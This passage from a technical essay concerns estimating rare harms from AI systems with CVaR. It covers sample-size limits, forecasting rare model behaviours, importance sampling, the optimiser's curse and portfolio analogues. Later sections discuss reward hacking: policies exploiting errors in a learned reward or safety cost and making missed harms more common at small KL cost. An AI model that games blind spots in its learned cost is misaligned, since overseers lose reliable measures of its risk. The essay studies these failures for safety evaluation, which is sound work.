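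More refined estimators have the same problem. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* constructs an estimator for data in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of points may be corrupt. The estimator splits the sample into blocks, caps extreme losses and takes a median across the blocks. When costs have a finite mean square $M$, corruption still leaves an error of order $\sqrt{M\varepsilon}/\alpha$. With $M = 100$ and one corrupt score in 10,000, that is 10, as large as the CVaR. When corrupt scores are as common as real harms, the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two, so someone has to look at the highest-scoring cases.

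## How much data does it take to notice a small risk?

Looking at the highest-scoring cases helps only if the sample contains the harm. If a harm has probability $p$ and an operator labels $n$ independent requests, the chance that none of them contains it is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. In the running example, an operator who labels 10,000 requests has a 37% chance of seeing no harm and therefore estimating the CVaR at 0.

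| Labelled requests | Expected harms | Chance of seeing none | Standard deviation of the CVaR estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 32 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% | 5.8 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically 0 | 1 |

The true CVaR is 10, and the last column is $10/\sqrt{np}$. Getting the CVaR to within about 10% therefore takes a hundred harms, or a million labelled requests. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) say in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that an event with probability one in 100,000 requires about a million samples, which would yield only ten occurrences. They also mention that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-10,000 harm would happen 250,000 times a day, which is why *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that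 events nobody saw during development can become prominent after release.

### What a clean record rules out

An operator who has seen no harm can still put a limit on how common it is. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p \approx \ln 20 / n \approx 3/n$, and any larger $p$ would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. This is the rule of three: after $n$ trials without an event, $3/n$ is a 95% upper confidence bound on its probability. For 10,000 clean requests the bound is 3 in 10,000. If no harm can cost more than 1,000, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is then at most

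$$\frac{0.0003 \times 1000}{0.01} = 30.$$

The cap of 1,000 has to come from outside the data. With a cap of a million, the same clean record gives a bound of 30,000.

By this rule, showing that the CVaR is within a budget of 1 takes 300,000 clean requests, because $p$ must be below one in 100,000. A system that exactly meets this budget would pass the test only 5% of the time. For an even chance of passing, a system's harms must be about four times rarer than the budget requires.

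Drug safety researchers have used the rule for decades. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 patients, but also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. If the labelling catches only half of all harms, the bound must double to $6/n$, which raises the CVaR bound in the example from 30 to 60. The rule can also overstate a risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators want companies to use it for side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale. A side effect that never occurred among 3,000 trial patients then gets a frequency of one in 1,000, even if it affects only one patient in 100,000.

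Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to using such bounds in further calculations. Suppose an operator checks 10,000 requests for twenty kinds of harm and finds none. Each kind has a CVaR bound of 30, and adding them gives 600. But applying the rule to all twenty kinds together gives 30, because the same 10,000 requests contain no harm of any kind. Winkler and colleagues would use a Bayesian estimate with a prior based on what people know about the risk. With priors meant to express ignorance, the estimate still depends on which one is chosen when there are no events. After 10,000 clean requests, a uniform prior on $p$ gives an expected CVaR of about 10, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 5.

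### Two worlds with the same data

Could a cleverer estimator get more out of a clean record? Imagine two worlds with the same system and the same requests. A rare kind of request, with probability $p$, costs 0 in world A and $M$ in world B. Everything else costs 0 in both. As long as the sample contains none of the rare requests, the labels are identical, so any estimator gives the same answer in both worlds. But the true CVaRs are 0 in A and, for $p \le \alpha$, $pM/\alpha$ in B. The answer must therefore be wrong by at least half that difference in one of them, and the average error in the worse world is at least

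$$\frac{1}{2}\,(1-p)^n\,\frac{pM}{\alpha}.$$

In the running example, this is 4.5 for 1,000 requests and 1.8 for 10,000. With far fewer than $1/p$ samples, the factor $(1-p)^n$ is close to 1, so the data barely help distinguish a CVaR of 0 from one of 10.

A model that learns the cost may correctly estimate it for a harm missing from its training data, if that harm resembles ones in the data. The estimate depends on an assumption about which requests are alike. The sample is no test of that assumption, because the same data would also fit a world in which the resemblance is misleading.

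Statisticians know the argument as Le Cam's method. In *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) it gives a general lower bound for estimating a risk measure $\rho$ from $n$ samples. For any two distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$, every estimator has a worst-case average error of at least

$$\frac{1}{8}\,\big|\rho(P_1) - \rho(P_2)\big|\,e^{-n\,D(P_1\|P_2)}.$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the average evidence one sample provides that it came from $P_1$ and not $P_2$. For worlds A and B, $D = -\ln(1-p)$, so the exponential is again $(1-p)^n$.

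Without a cap on the cost, no number of samples is enough. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) points out that moving an arbitrarily small probability to an extreme cost barely changes the KL divergence but can change the CVaR by any amount. A harm of one million with a probability of one in ten million has a CVaR of 10, the same as the harm in the running example, but a sample of 10,000 requests would miss it 99.9% of the time.

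### Only the tail of the sample counts

Suppose now that a harm of cost $M$ has probability $\alpha$ in one world and $\alpha - \delta$ in the other, so that any decent sample contains some. The CVaRs are $M$ and $M(1 - \delta/\alpha)$. A sample of $n$ contains about $\alpha n$ harms, give or take $\sqrt{\alpha n}$, so the two worlds are hard to tell apart until $n\delta$ exceeds $\sqrt{\alpha n}$. At that point the gap between the CVaRs is

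$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}.$$

An ordinary average of costs between 0 and $M$ has an error of at most about $M/\sqrt{n}$, so a CVaR estimate is roughly as precise as an average over $\alpha n$ samples. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a CVaR estimate from 10,000 requests is roughly as precise as an average over 100. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves a limit of this type for any method that minimises CVaR from samples, using two distributions with a KL divergence of at most $8\delta^2/\alpha$. The estimator is limited in the same way because it averages the worst 100 costs and uses the other 9,900 only to find where the tail begins. In the running example, even 100 is an overestimate, because about 99 of the worst 100 costs are zeros.

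Uncapped costs need still more data. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) shows that if their mean square is finite, the chance of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $8\exp(-c\,n\,\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $c$ depends on the distribution. The number of samples needed grows as $1/\alpha^2$ instead of $1/\alpha$, because a smaller tail can contain larger costs without changing the mean square.

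The heaviest tails have an infinite mean square. If only the average of $C^{1+\lambda}$ is finite, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* shows that the error falls as $n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$ and that no method has a better rate. Reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times the data at $\lambda = 1$, but 1,000 times at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 100 billion times at $\lambda = 0.1$. If the samples depend on one another, as successive turns of a conversation do, the effective sample size is smaller by a factor of about $\log n$. The paper also proves that under heavy tails a single observation can reverse which of two options looks better, even if their true CVaRs are far apart. This becomes less likely as the sample grows, but only slowly.

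Training a model to recognise the harm runs into the same shortage. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves that the error of the fitted coefficients shrinks with the square root of the number of events, whatever the total sample size. If a million labelled requests include 100 harms, those 100 roughly determine how much information the data contain. An analyst can discard most of the harmless requests with almost no loss of accuracy, as long as the rest still far outnumber the harms. Duplicating the harms adds no information and may even increase the error. Somebody still has to find the harms first, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling produces only one example per $1/p$ attempts.

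### False alarms

So far the labels have been correct. Suppose instead that a detector labels the requests, catching 90% of harms and raising a false alarm on 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests with 100 harms, it flags 90 of the harms and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. It therefore flags 1.01% of all requests, and only 0.9% of those are harms. If each flag counts as a harm of cost 1,000, flagged requests make up the entire worst 1%, and the estimated CVaR is 1,000 instead of 10.

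| False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are real | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 109 |
| 0.01% | 47% | 19 |
| 0.001% | 90% | 10 |

The false-alarm rate has to be well below the rate of the harm before the estimate is any good. (The last row is exactly right only because one missed harm in ten happens to offset the false alarms.)

Subtracting the false alarms requires knowing the false-alarm rate very precisely. With sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of requests flagged is $sp + f(1-p)$, which the operator can solve for the probability of harm $p$. If $f is really 1.01% and the operator uses 1.00%, the estimate of $p$ roughly doubles. Measuring $f$ to a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about a million correctly labelled harmless requests, so using the detector saves no labelling.

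Checking only the flagged requests takes much less work. Reviewers who are never wrong would find 90 of the 100 harms by reading 10,089 requests instead of a million. Even a random sample of the flags is useful, because reviewers can use it to estimate their average cost, which is about 8.9. Scoring every flag at that average gives a CVaR of 8.9. As with predicted means, this works because the flagged group is about the size of the tail.

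Human reviewers also raise false alarms. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* had 30 reviewers judge whether medical cases involved an adverse event. By its estimates, the average reviewer recognised 65% of the adverse events and cleared 82% of the other cases. If one such reviewer checked each flag, the reviewers would confirm about 59 real harms and mistake about 1,800 false alarms for harms.

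A panel does better, but the number of votes it needs depends on how common the harm is. In that study, where about 46% of the cases were adverse events, a case with 14 votes out of 30 had a more than 99% chance of being real. If only 0.9% of flagged cases were real, the same 14 votes would give a probability of about 62%, and it would take 16 votes to exceed 99%. This assumes that reviewers err independently, which is optimistic if they all find the same cases confusing.

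### Forecasting from near misses

An evaluation can also record how close each request came to causing harm. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a single response will almost certainly look safe, but the remaining one in 1,000 is informative. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast harms that don't occur in testing. Their method has four steps:

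1. For each test query, measure the elicitation probability $q$, the chance that a response to it shows the bad behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln q)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line $\ln S = a\psi + b$, where $S$ is the fraction of queries that score at least $\psi$.
4. For a deployment of $n$ queries, set $S = 1/n$, read off the score $-(\ln n + b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability.

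Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability $q$ of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. Then $-\ln q$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On a straight line in $\psi$, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, reaching about 2.05 at one query in 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore $e^{-2.05}$, or 13%, compared with around 1% for the worst in a test of 1,000. The method extrapolates the VaR of the elicitation probability to a tail mass of $1/n$.

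Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of three limiting forms. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores should belong to the Gumbel class, but the main evidence is that the forecasts work.

They tested the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these and compared the forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, on two versions of Claude and their base models. As a baseline they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Average errors, in orders of magnitude, were:

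| What they forecast | Straight line | Normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad response (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so the others must have missed by more than a factor of 100 on average. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while the baseline did so 72% of the time. Most experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because this takes a single pass through the model. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for the keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest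 elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

All of these experiments drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution, and no deployment was more than about a thousand times larger than its test. The queries for a substance came from one prompt template, so they were probably more alike than real users' requests.

### Training a model so that the forecast works

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse how such a forecast goes wrong. They divide its error, the forecast minus the highest score in deployment, into three main terms:

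$$\text{error} \approx \text{noise} + \text{curvature} - \text{missing kind}.$$

The noise comes from the random positions of the top few scores. Its distribution is the same for every model apart from scale, and with ten scores it makes the forecast slightly too high on average. The usual formula gives the highest of 1,000 scores a rarity of about one in 1,000, but on a log scale its true rarity is greater on average, so the fitted line is too steep.

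Curvature is the effect of a tail that isn't straight. If the tail is heavier than the line assumes, scores keep rising faster than forecast and the estimate is too low. If it is lighter, the estimate is too high. (For some tails, including the power laws common in finance, a fourth term is as large as the noise.)

The missing-kind term, which Schwarzer and Niekum call the occupancy term, arises when deployment contains a rare kind of dangerous input that the test lacks. It can only make the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, attacks optimised against the model made up 0.32% of the prompts. By the same formula $(1-p)^n$ as before, a test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, in which case its top scores all come from milder ones. Near misses therefore help to forecast a harm only if its weaker forms appear in the test.

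Schwarzer and Niekum also tested real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The score was the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose for its large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude for a deployment only about eight times larger than the test. In the earlier study, only 34% of forecasts were too low, and real prompts are more varied than prompts from one template.

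Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its risk is easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast risk in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. A model could satisfy this objective by becoming uniformly dangerous. In a version without safeguards, the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5 as the forecast improved. They therefore apply only changes that would lower a risk score or, in a gentler version, penalise any rise above the original score.

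| Setting | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Password game | 60 times | 7.7 times |
| Gridworld with rare traps | 14 times | 3.7 times |
| Harder password game, minimal change | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Toxic WildChat prompts, minimal change | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |

In the password game, training the model to leak less improved the forecast by a factor of less than 6. In the gridworld, where an agent has to avoid traps on its way to a goal, ordinary training for higher return did as well as the new method, improving the forecast by a factor of 15. Correcting the forecasts afterwards, using their errors on the training tasks, raised the factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

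The gain on real prompts is modest. The first attempts on those prompts ruined the models' replies, but the gentler version left them intact. The method needs large sets of scored inputs for training, so it saves data only when an operator will later make many forecasts from small tests. It can help with a rare kind of failure only if the training sets contain that kind or a similar one.

### Making rare outputs common

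Importance sampling takes the opposite approach: it produces the rare event on purpose and then corrects for having done so. One draws inputs from a distribution $Q$ under which the event is common, and weights each by how much likelier it was under the original distribution $P$:

$$P(\text{event}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ causes the event}\}\right].$$

If $Q$ makes every harmful request in the running example a thousand times likelier, one sample in ten is harmful, and each harmful sample is given a weight of 1/1,000. A thousand samples from $Q$ are then enough to estimate the probability of harm to within about 10%, compared with a million samples from the original distribution.

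Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating small probabilities on three small language models of one to four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a random input makes a particular token (a word or part of a word) the model's top choice. Wu and Hilton selected tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and established the true values with about 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of input. Each method was then given 65,536 runs of the model. Two versions of importance sampling, which used the model's gradients to search for inputs that trigger the token, did best. A method that fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates it came second. A simple bell-curve fit was hardly better than guessing a constant.

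Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which is not always possible. In Wu and Hilton's example, a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, so nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, even though that output's probability is easy to work out by treating the hash as random. Some searches in their experiments also failed and produced estimates of zero. Their error measure is infinite at zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but an operator wouldn't know those probabilities.

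In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a measure that can handle zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The activation method tended to overestimate, so it did best when underestimates carried a heavy penalty. When overestimates and underestimates carried roughly equal penalties, their new method usually did best. It splits the rare event into stages, so a one-in-10,000 event can be treated as four successive one-in-ten steps, each of which a small sample can measure.

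The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues applies staged sampling to full responses. It pauses the model partway through a batch of responses, copies the beginnings that seem likely to lead to the rare event, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays the same. Poor guesses about which beginnings to copy make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. For systems that act in the world, causing many severe failures on purpose may itself be dangerous, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out.

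### When the score is blind to the harm

Liu and colleagues' method gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that a score exceeds a threshold. They note that in practice the score usually comes from a learned evaluator, such as a reward model trained on human preferences. If this learned cost assigns 0 to a harm, the harm never exceeds the threshold, so even a correct estimate counts it as never happening. Importance sampling isn't steered toward the harm, and a line fitted to the top scores describes other requests. In the two-worlds argument, the learned scores now have the same distribution in both worlds, so the KL divergence is zero and the lower bound on the error doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

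It is easier to show that a measure misses only some failures. The risk score in Schwarzer and Niekum's password game uses only the first token of a reply, so they also sampled longer replies to check it. Before their training, one model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and 170 of those leaks came only after the first token. They found these leaks with a check that didn't use the score. A keyword search like Jones and colleagues' has a similar gap, because it counts harmful instructions that avoid the keyword as safe.

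To discover a harm that the learned cost doesn't capture, auditors have to label requests selected without using that cost. If the harm has no known warning signs, the requests have to be selected at random. If the harm occurs in one in 10,000 requests, it takes 30,000 audits to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once, or about 46,000 if the auditors recognise it only 65% of the time.

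## What happens when decisions are optimised against an estimated tail?

Operators usually estimate a risk so that they can choose between systems or train one, and using the estimate this way adds further error.

Suppose an operator has ten versions of the system in the running example, all with the same harm and so the same CVaR of 10 at $\alpha = 0.01$. The operator tests each version on 100,000 requests and releases the one with the lowest estimate. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2, but the lowest of the ten estimates is only 5.5 on average.

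| Requests per version | Average estimate, one version | Lowest of 10 | Lowest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 8.5 | 7.6 |

This is the optimiser's curse: the option with the lowest estimated risk tends to be one whose risk was underestimated. If $\rho_i$ is the true risk of option $i$ and $\hat\rho_i$ an estimate that is right on average, then

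$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat\rho_i\big] \;\le\; \min_i \mathbb{E}[\hat\rho_i] \;=\; \min_i \rho_i.$$

A version can pass a budget for estimated CVaR even if its true CVaR is over the budget. When CVaR is estimated from 100,000 requests, a version with a true CVaR of 10 has a 6.7% chance of passing a budget of 5. With ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 50%.

The same inequality affects a CVaR estimate even when there is only one option. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula minimises over the threshold $t$, and an analyst who computes it from a sample picks the $t$ that gives the lowest value on that sample. The estimate is therefore too low on average, unless the best $t$ is the same in practically every sample, as here, where it is 0.

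Since the ten versions are equally risky, picking the wrong one does no harm beyond giving the operator a misleading estimate. The problem is worse when some versions' risks are harder to detect than others'. Suppose version A is the usual system and version B has a one-in-a-million chance per request of a harm costing 200,000. B's CVaR is 20, twice A's. If each is tested on 10,000 requests, B shows no harm 99% of the time and A only 37% of the time. Although both estimates are right on average, B looks better in 63% of tests, A looks better in about 1%, and the rest are ties.

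### How much worse optimisation makes it

The clearest measurements come from portfolio choice. In *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009) simulated an investor who divides money between five assets, modelled on American stock indices, to minimise the CVaR of past returns at $\alpha = 0.01$. They built three markets. Monthly returns in the first follow a normal distribution. The other two add a 5% chance each month of a crash that hits all the assets together, with losses that have an exponential tail in one market and a heavier power-law tail in the other. For each market and each length of history, they ran the simulation 50 times and compared the CVaR that the investor calculated with the true CVaR of the chosen portfolio.

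The ranges over the 50 repetitions, in per cent of the investment per month, were:

| Market | Months of data | CVaR the investor calculated | True CVaR | True CVaR when minimising variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 1.7–3.8 | 4.7–7.2 | 4.7–5.6 |
| Normal | 400 | 3.8–5.0 | 4.6–5.6 | 4.6–4.7 |
| Exponential crashes | 50 | 1.9–47 | 22–111 | 23–24 |
| Exponential crashes | 400 | 12–34 | 22–29 | 23–24 |
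| Power-law crashes | 50 | 2.6–6.9 | 10–28 | 9.9–22 |
| Power-law crashes | 400 | 5.6–9.5 | 9.9–12 | 9.8–16 |

With 50 months of data in the normal market, even the highest of the 50 calculated figures was below the lowest true one. The same happened with power-law crashes. At this length the worst 1% of the data is half a month, so the investor is really minimising the single worst month. (Losses above 100% are possible because the investor may sell assets short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply.)

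To separate the effect of optimisation from ordinary estimation error, Lim and colleagues also drew portfolios at random and estimated their CVaR from the same kind of data. These estimates were only slightly too low on the whole, so optimisation produced most of the gap.

As the last column of the table shows, with 50 months of data, investors who ignored the tail and minimised variance usually ended up with a lower and more predictable true CVaR than those who minimised CVaR directly, because estimating variance uses every month of data. That advantage disappears when the history is long and the crashes are severe. With 400 months of data and power-law crashes, the worst result was 12% for minimising CVaR and 16% for minimising variance.

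### When there is no minimum at all

Sometimes the optimisation has no solution. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, explain why with two assets, two periods of data and the worst-case measure. Suppose asset A returned 1% and then −2%, while asset B returned 2% and then −1%. An investor puts a share $w$ of the money in A and $1-w$ in B. The losses in the two periods are $w - 2$ and $w + 1$ percent, so the worst is $w + 1$, which falls without limit as $w$ becomes more negative. At $w = -100$, the investor shorts A for 100 times the money invested and puts the proceeds into B, and the portfolio would have gained at least 99% in both periods. If each asset had done better than the other in one period, one loss would have risen as the other fell, and some value of $w$ would have minimised the worst loss.

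The argument extends to every coherent measure and any number of assets. Suppose portfolio $u$ beat portfolio $v$ by at least some $m > 0$ in every observation.

1. Buy $u$ and sell $v$ short. The combination $u - v$ costs at most $-m$ in every observation, so monotonicity and translation invariance give $\rho(u-v) \le -m$.
2. Take any portfolio $w$ and add $a$ units of this combination. The shares still sum to 1, because those of $u - v$ sum to 0.
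3. By subadditivity and positive homogeneity,
$$\rho\big(w + a(u-v)\big) \;\le\; \rho(w) + a\,\rho(u-v) \;\le\; \rho(w) - am.$$

Since $a$ can be as large as one likes, no portfolio has the lowest risk. The proof uses all four coherence properties. (Kondor and Varga-Haszonits state the theorem for a $u$ that never does worse and does better at least once, but with ties the first step can fail, since the worst-case risk of $u - v$ is then 0. Continuous returns practically never tie.)

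True dominance of this kind would be free money, and markets rarely offer it. In a finite sample it can arise by luck, and more assets give more combinations that might get lucky. For the worst-case measure and returns from a broad family that includes the normal distribution, the probability that a minimum exists with $N$ assets and $T$ observations is

$$\frac{1}{2^{T-1}}\sum_{k=N-1}^{T-1}\binom{T-1}{k}.$$

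The probability that the optimisation succeeds with $N$ assets and $T$ observations equals the chance of at least $N-1$ heads in $T-1$ coin tosses. With 100 observations, it fails about 1% of the time for 40 assets, 42% for 50 and 96% for 60. As $N$ and $T$ grow, the shift from success to failure becomes a sharp threshold at one asset for every two observations.

For CVaR with a small $\alpha$, the threshold is also close to one half. Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, compare this with variance, which breaks down only when there are as many assets as observations. A larger $\alpha$ uses more of the data but lowers the threshold for CVaR, because the average then includes more gains and is more easily driven below zero. The optimisation is also unreliable well before the ratio of assets to observations reaches the threshold. For normal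 returns, the true CVaR of the chosen portfolio, relative to the best achievable, grows without bound as the ratio approaches the threshold. Caccioli and colleagues conclude that keeping errors acceptable requires far more data than large investors can get.

A ban on short selling, or any other limit on positions, guarantees that a solution exists. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits argue that this hides the instability but doesn't remove it. The optimiser takes the largest allowed position in whichever asset happened to do well in the sample, and in the next sample it may reach a different limit. They consider this worse in one respect, because a position at its limit looks normal, while an infinite position is obviously wrong. A policy that picks actions resembles an investor who can't sell short, since no action can have a negative probability, but the policy can still put all its probability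 on the action that happened to look best.

### Errors in a learned reward

Language-model training optimises against a learned score much more intensively than an operator choosing among ten versions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. Since nobody trusts the reward model far from its training data, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$:

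$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $U$ is the learned reward, $D$ is the KL divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. They show that whether keeping $D$ small limits the damage from a wrong reward depends on the tail of $X$.

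Their construction takes a high score $t$ and makes responses that score above it more common, until together they have probability $c/t$. All other responses become slightly rarer in proportion. The average score rises by about $c$ or more, because a share $c/t$ of responses now scores at least $t$. If $\bar F(t)$ was the original probability of scoring above $t$, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

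A tail is heavy when $\bar F(t)$ falls more slowly than every exponential. In that case $-\ln \bar F(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, and the whole expression goes to 0 as $t$ increases. For a gain of $c = 10$:

| Score threshold t | Share of responses above it | KL if the tail is 1/t³ | KL if the tail is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

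In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the original model on 99.999% of requests and produces a response with an enormous score on the rest. If such scores come from errors rather than exceptional quality, the true value hardly changes, while the learned reward rises by at least 10 with almost no penalty. A language model can implement this policy exactly, because adjusting the probability of each next token can produce any reweighting of whole responses.

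Light tails allow a much better outcome. Kwa and colleagues prove that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can make the true value as high as one likes. To check which case applied to reward models of the time, they scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open models, and 16,000 chatbot responses with the larger one. Most distributions looked close to normal, and none was clearly heavy-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring inputs, but using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 at a KL of 13.

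Earlier experiments had nevertheless found that too much optimisation makes responses worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption is the one that fails, because whatever gives a response an undeservedly high score also tends to make it bad.

### When the cost cannot fall below zero

A learned safety cost enters this problem as a reward of $-\hat C$, which can never exceed 0. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their construction. A policy therefore cannot make unlimited false gains by exploiting errors in a cost of this kind. In the running example, it could gain at most 0.1 per request, which is the whole of the original mean cost.

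But the construction also demonstrates that a policy can make a rare event far more common at a very small KL, and this holds for hazards too. Suppose that the learned cost assigns 0 to the harm in the running example, and that training makes the harm more frequent:

| Probability of harm | KL from the original | True mean cost | True CVaR at 0.01 | Learned CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
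| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0014 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Every request | 9.2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

A hundredfold increase requires a KL divergence of only 0.036. At that point, training has made the same change to the real system that the adversary in the reweighting form makes hypothetically at $\alpha = 0.01$. A correct CVaR of 10 for the original system would have shown that the mean cost could rise this far, but a learned CVaR of 0 does not.

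When the learned cost misses a harm, training makes harmful responses more likely only if they also earn more reward, as when a dangerous shortcut saves time. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a common factor, where $r$ is its reward. If harmful responses earn $4.6\beta$ more than the others, their odds rise about a hundredfold. With $\beta = 0.1$, this takes a reward advantage of only 0.46. A correct learned cost would have imposed a penalty of 1,000, which far outweighs that advantage.

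If true harms have a heavy tail and the learned cost misses the worst of them, the argument from the previous section also applies to the harm itself. A policy can then be arbitrarily close to the original in KL divergence and still have an arbitrarily large true mean cost. Optimisation favours such policies only if the harms come with higher reward. For a safety cost, the correlation between reward and missed harm therefore seems more important than whether the errors in the learned cost are heavy-tailed.

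### Penalising uncertain estimates

One remedy is to avoid options whose estimates are noisy. El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2011), in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*, add two constraints to the investor's problem, which limit the estimated variance of the portfolio's mean return and of its CVaR. In the notation used here, the second variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n\alpha^2}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[(C - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)_+\big].$$

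For the running example with 10,000 requests this is 100, which agrees with the standard deviation of 10 found earlier. Standard software can solve the problem, even though the constraint on this quantity makes it look intractable. El Karoui and colleagues prove that a convex version has the same solution in all but one special case, which they can also handle.

The simulations used ten stocks with 250 days of data. With normal returns, and with a related distribution that has heavier tails, the constraints brought portfolios closer to the best possible trade-off between return and CVaR and made them less variable. Minimising variance did better still, for the same reason as in the earlier experiments. In a market with exponential crashes, the constrained portfolios were the best on average, and minimising variance was no better than minimising the estimated CVaR.

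Despite these gains, a binding constraint introduces a bias that doesn't disappear with more data, and a constraint that is too tight leaves no feasible portfolio. A more serious problem for safety is that the variance is also estimated from the sample. The simulated crashes happened on one day in twenty, so 250 days contained about a dozen. But Version B's one-in-a-million harm would usually not appear in testing, so its estimated variance and CVaR would both be 0. The penalty would then strengthen the existing preference for B.

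Robust portfolio methods start from the source of the error instead. The investor specifies a set of plausible returns or return distributions and minimises the risk in the worst of them. In the two-asset example, suppose that each observed return could be wrong by up to $\delta$ percentage points. For negative $w$, the worst loss becomes

$$w + 1 + \delta(1 - 2w) \;=\; 1 + \delta + (1 - 2\delta)\,w.$$

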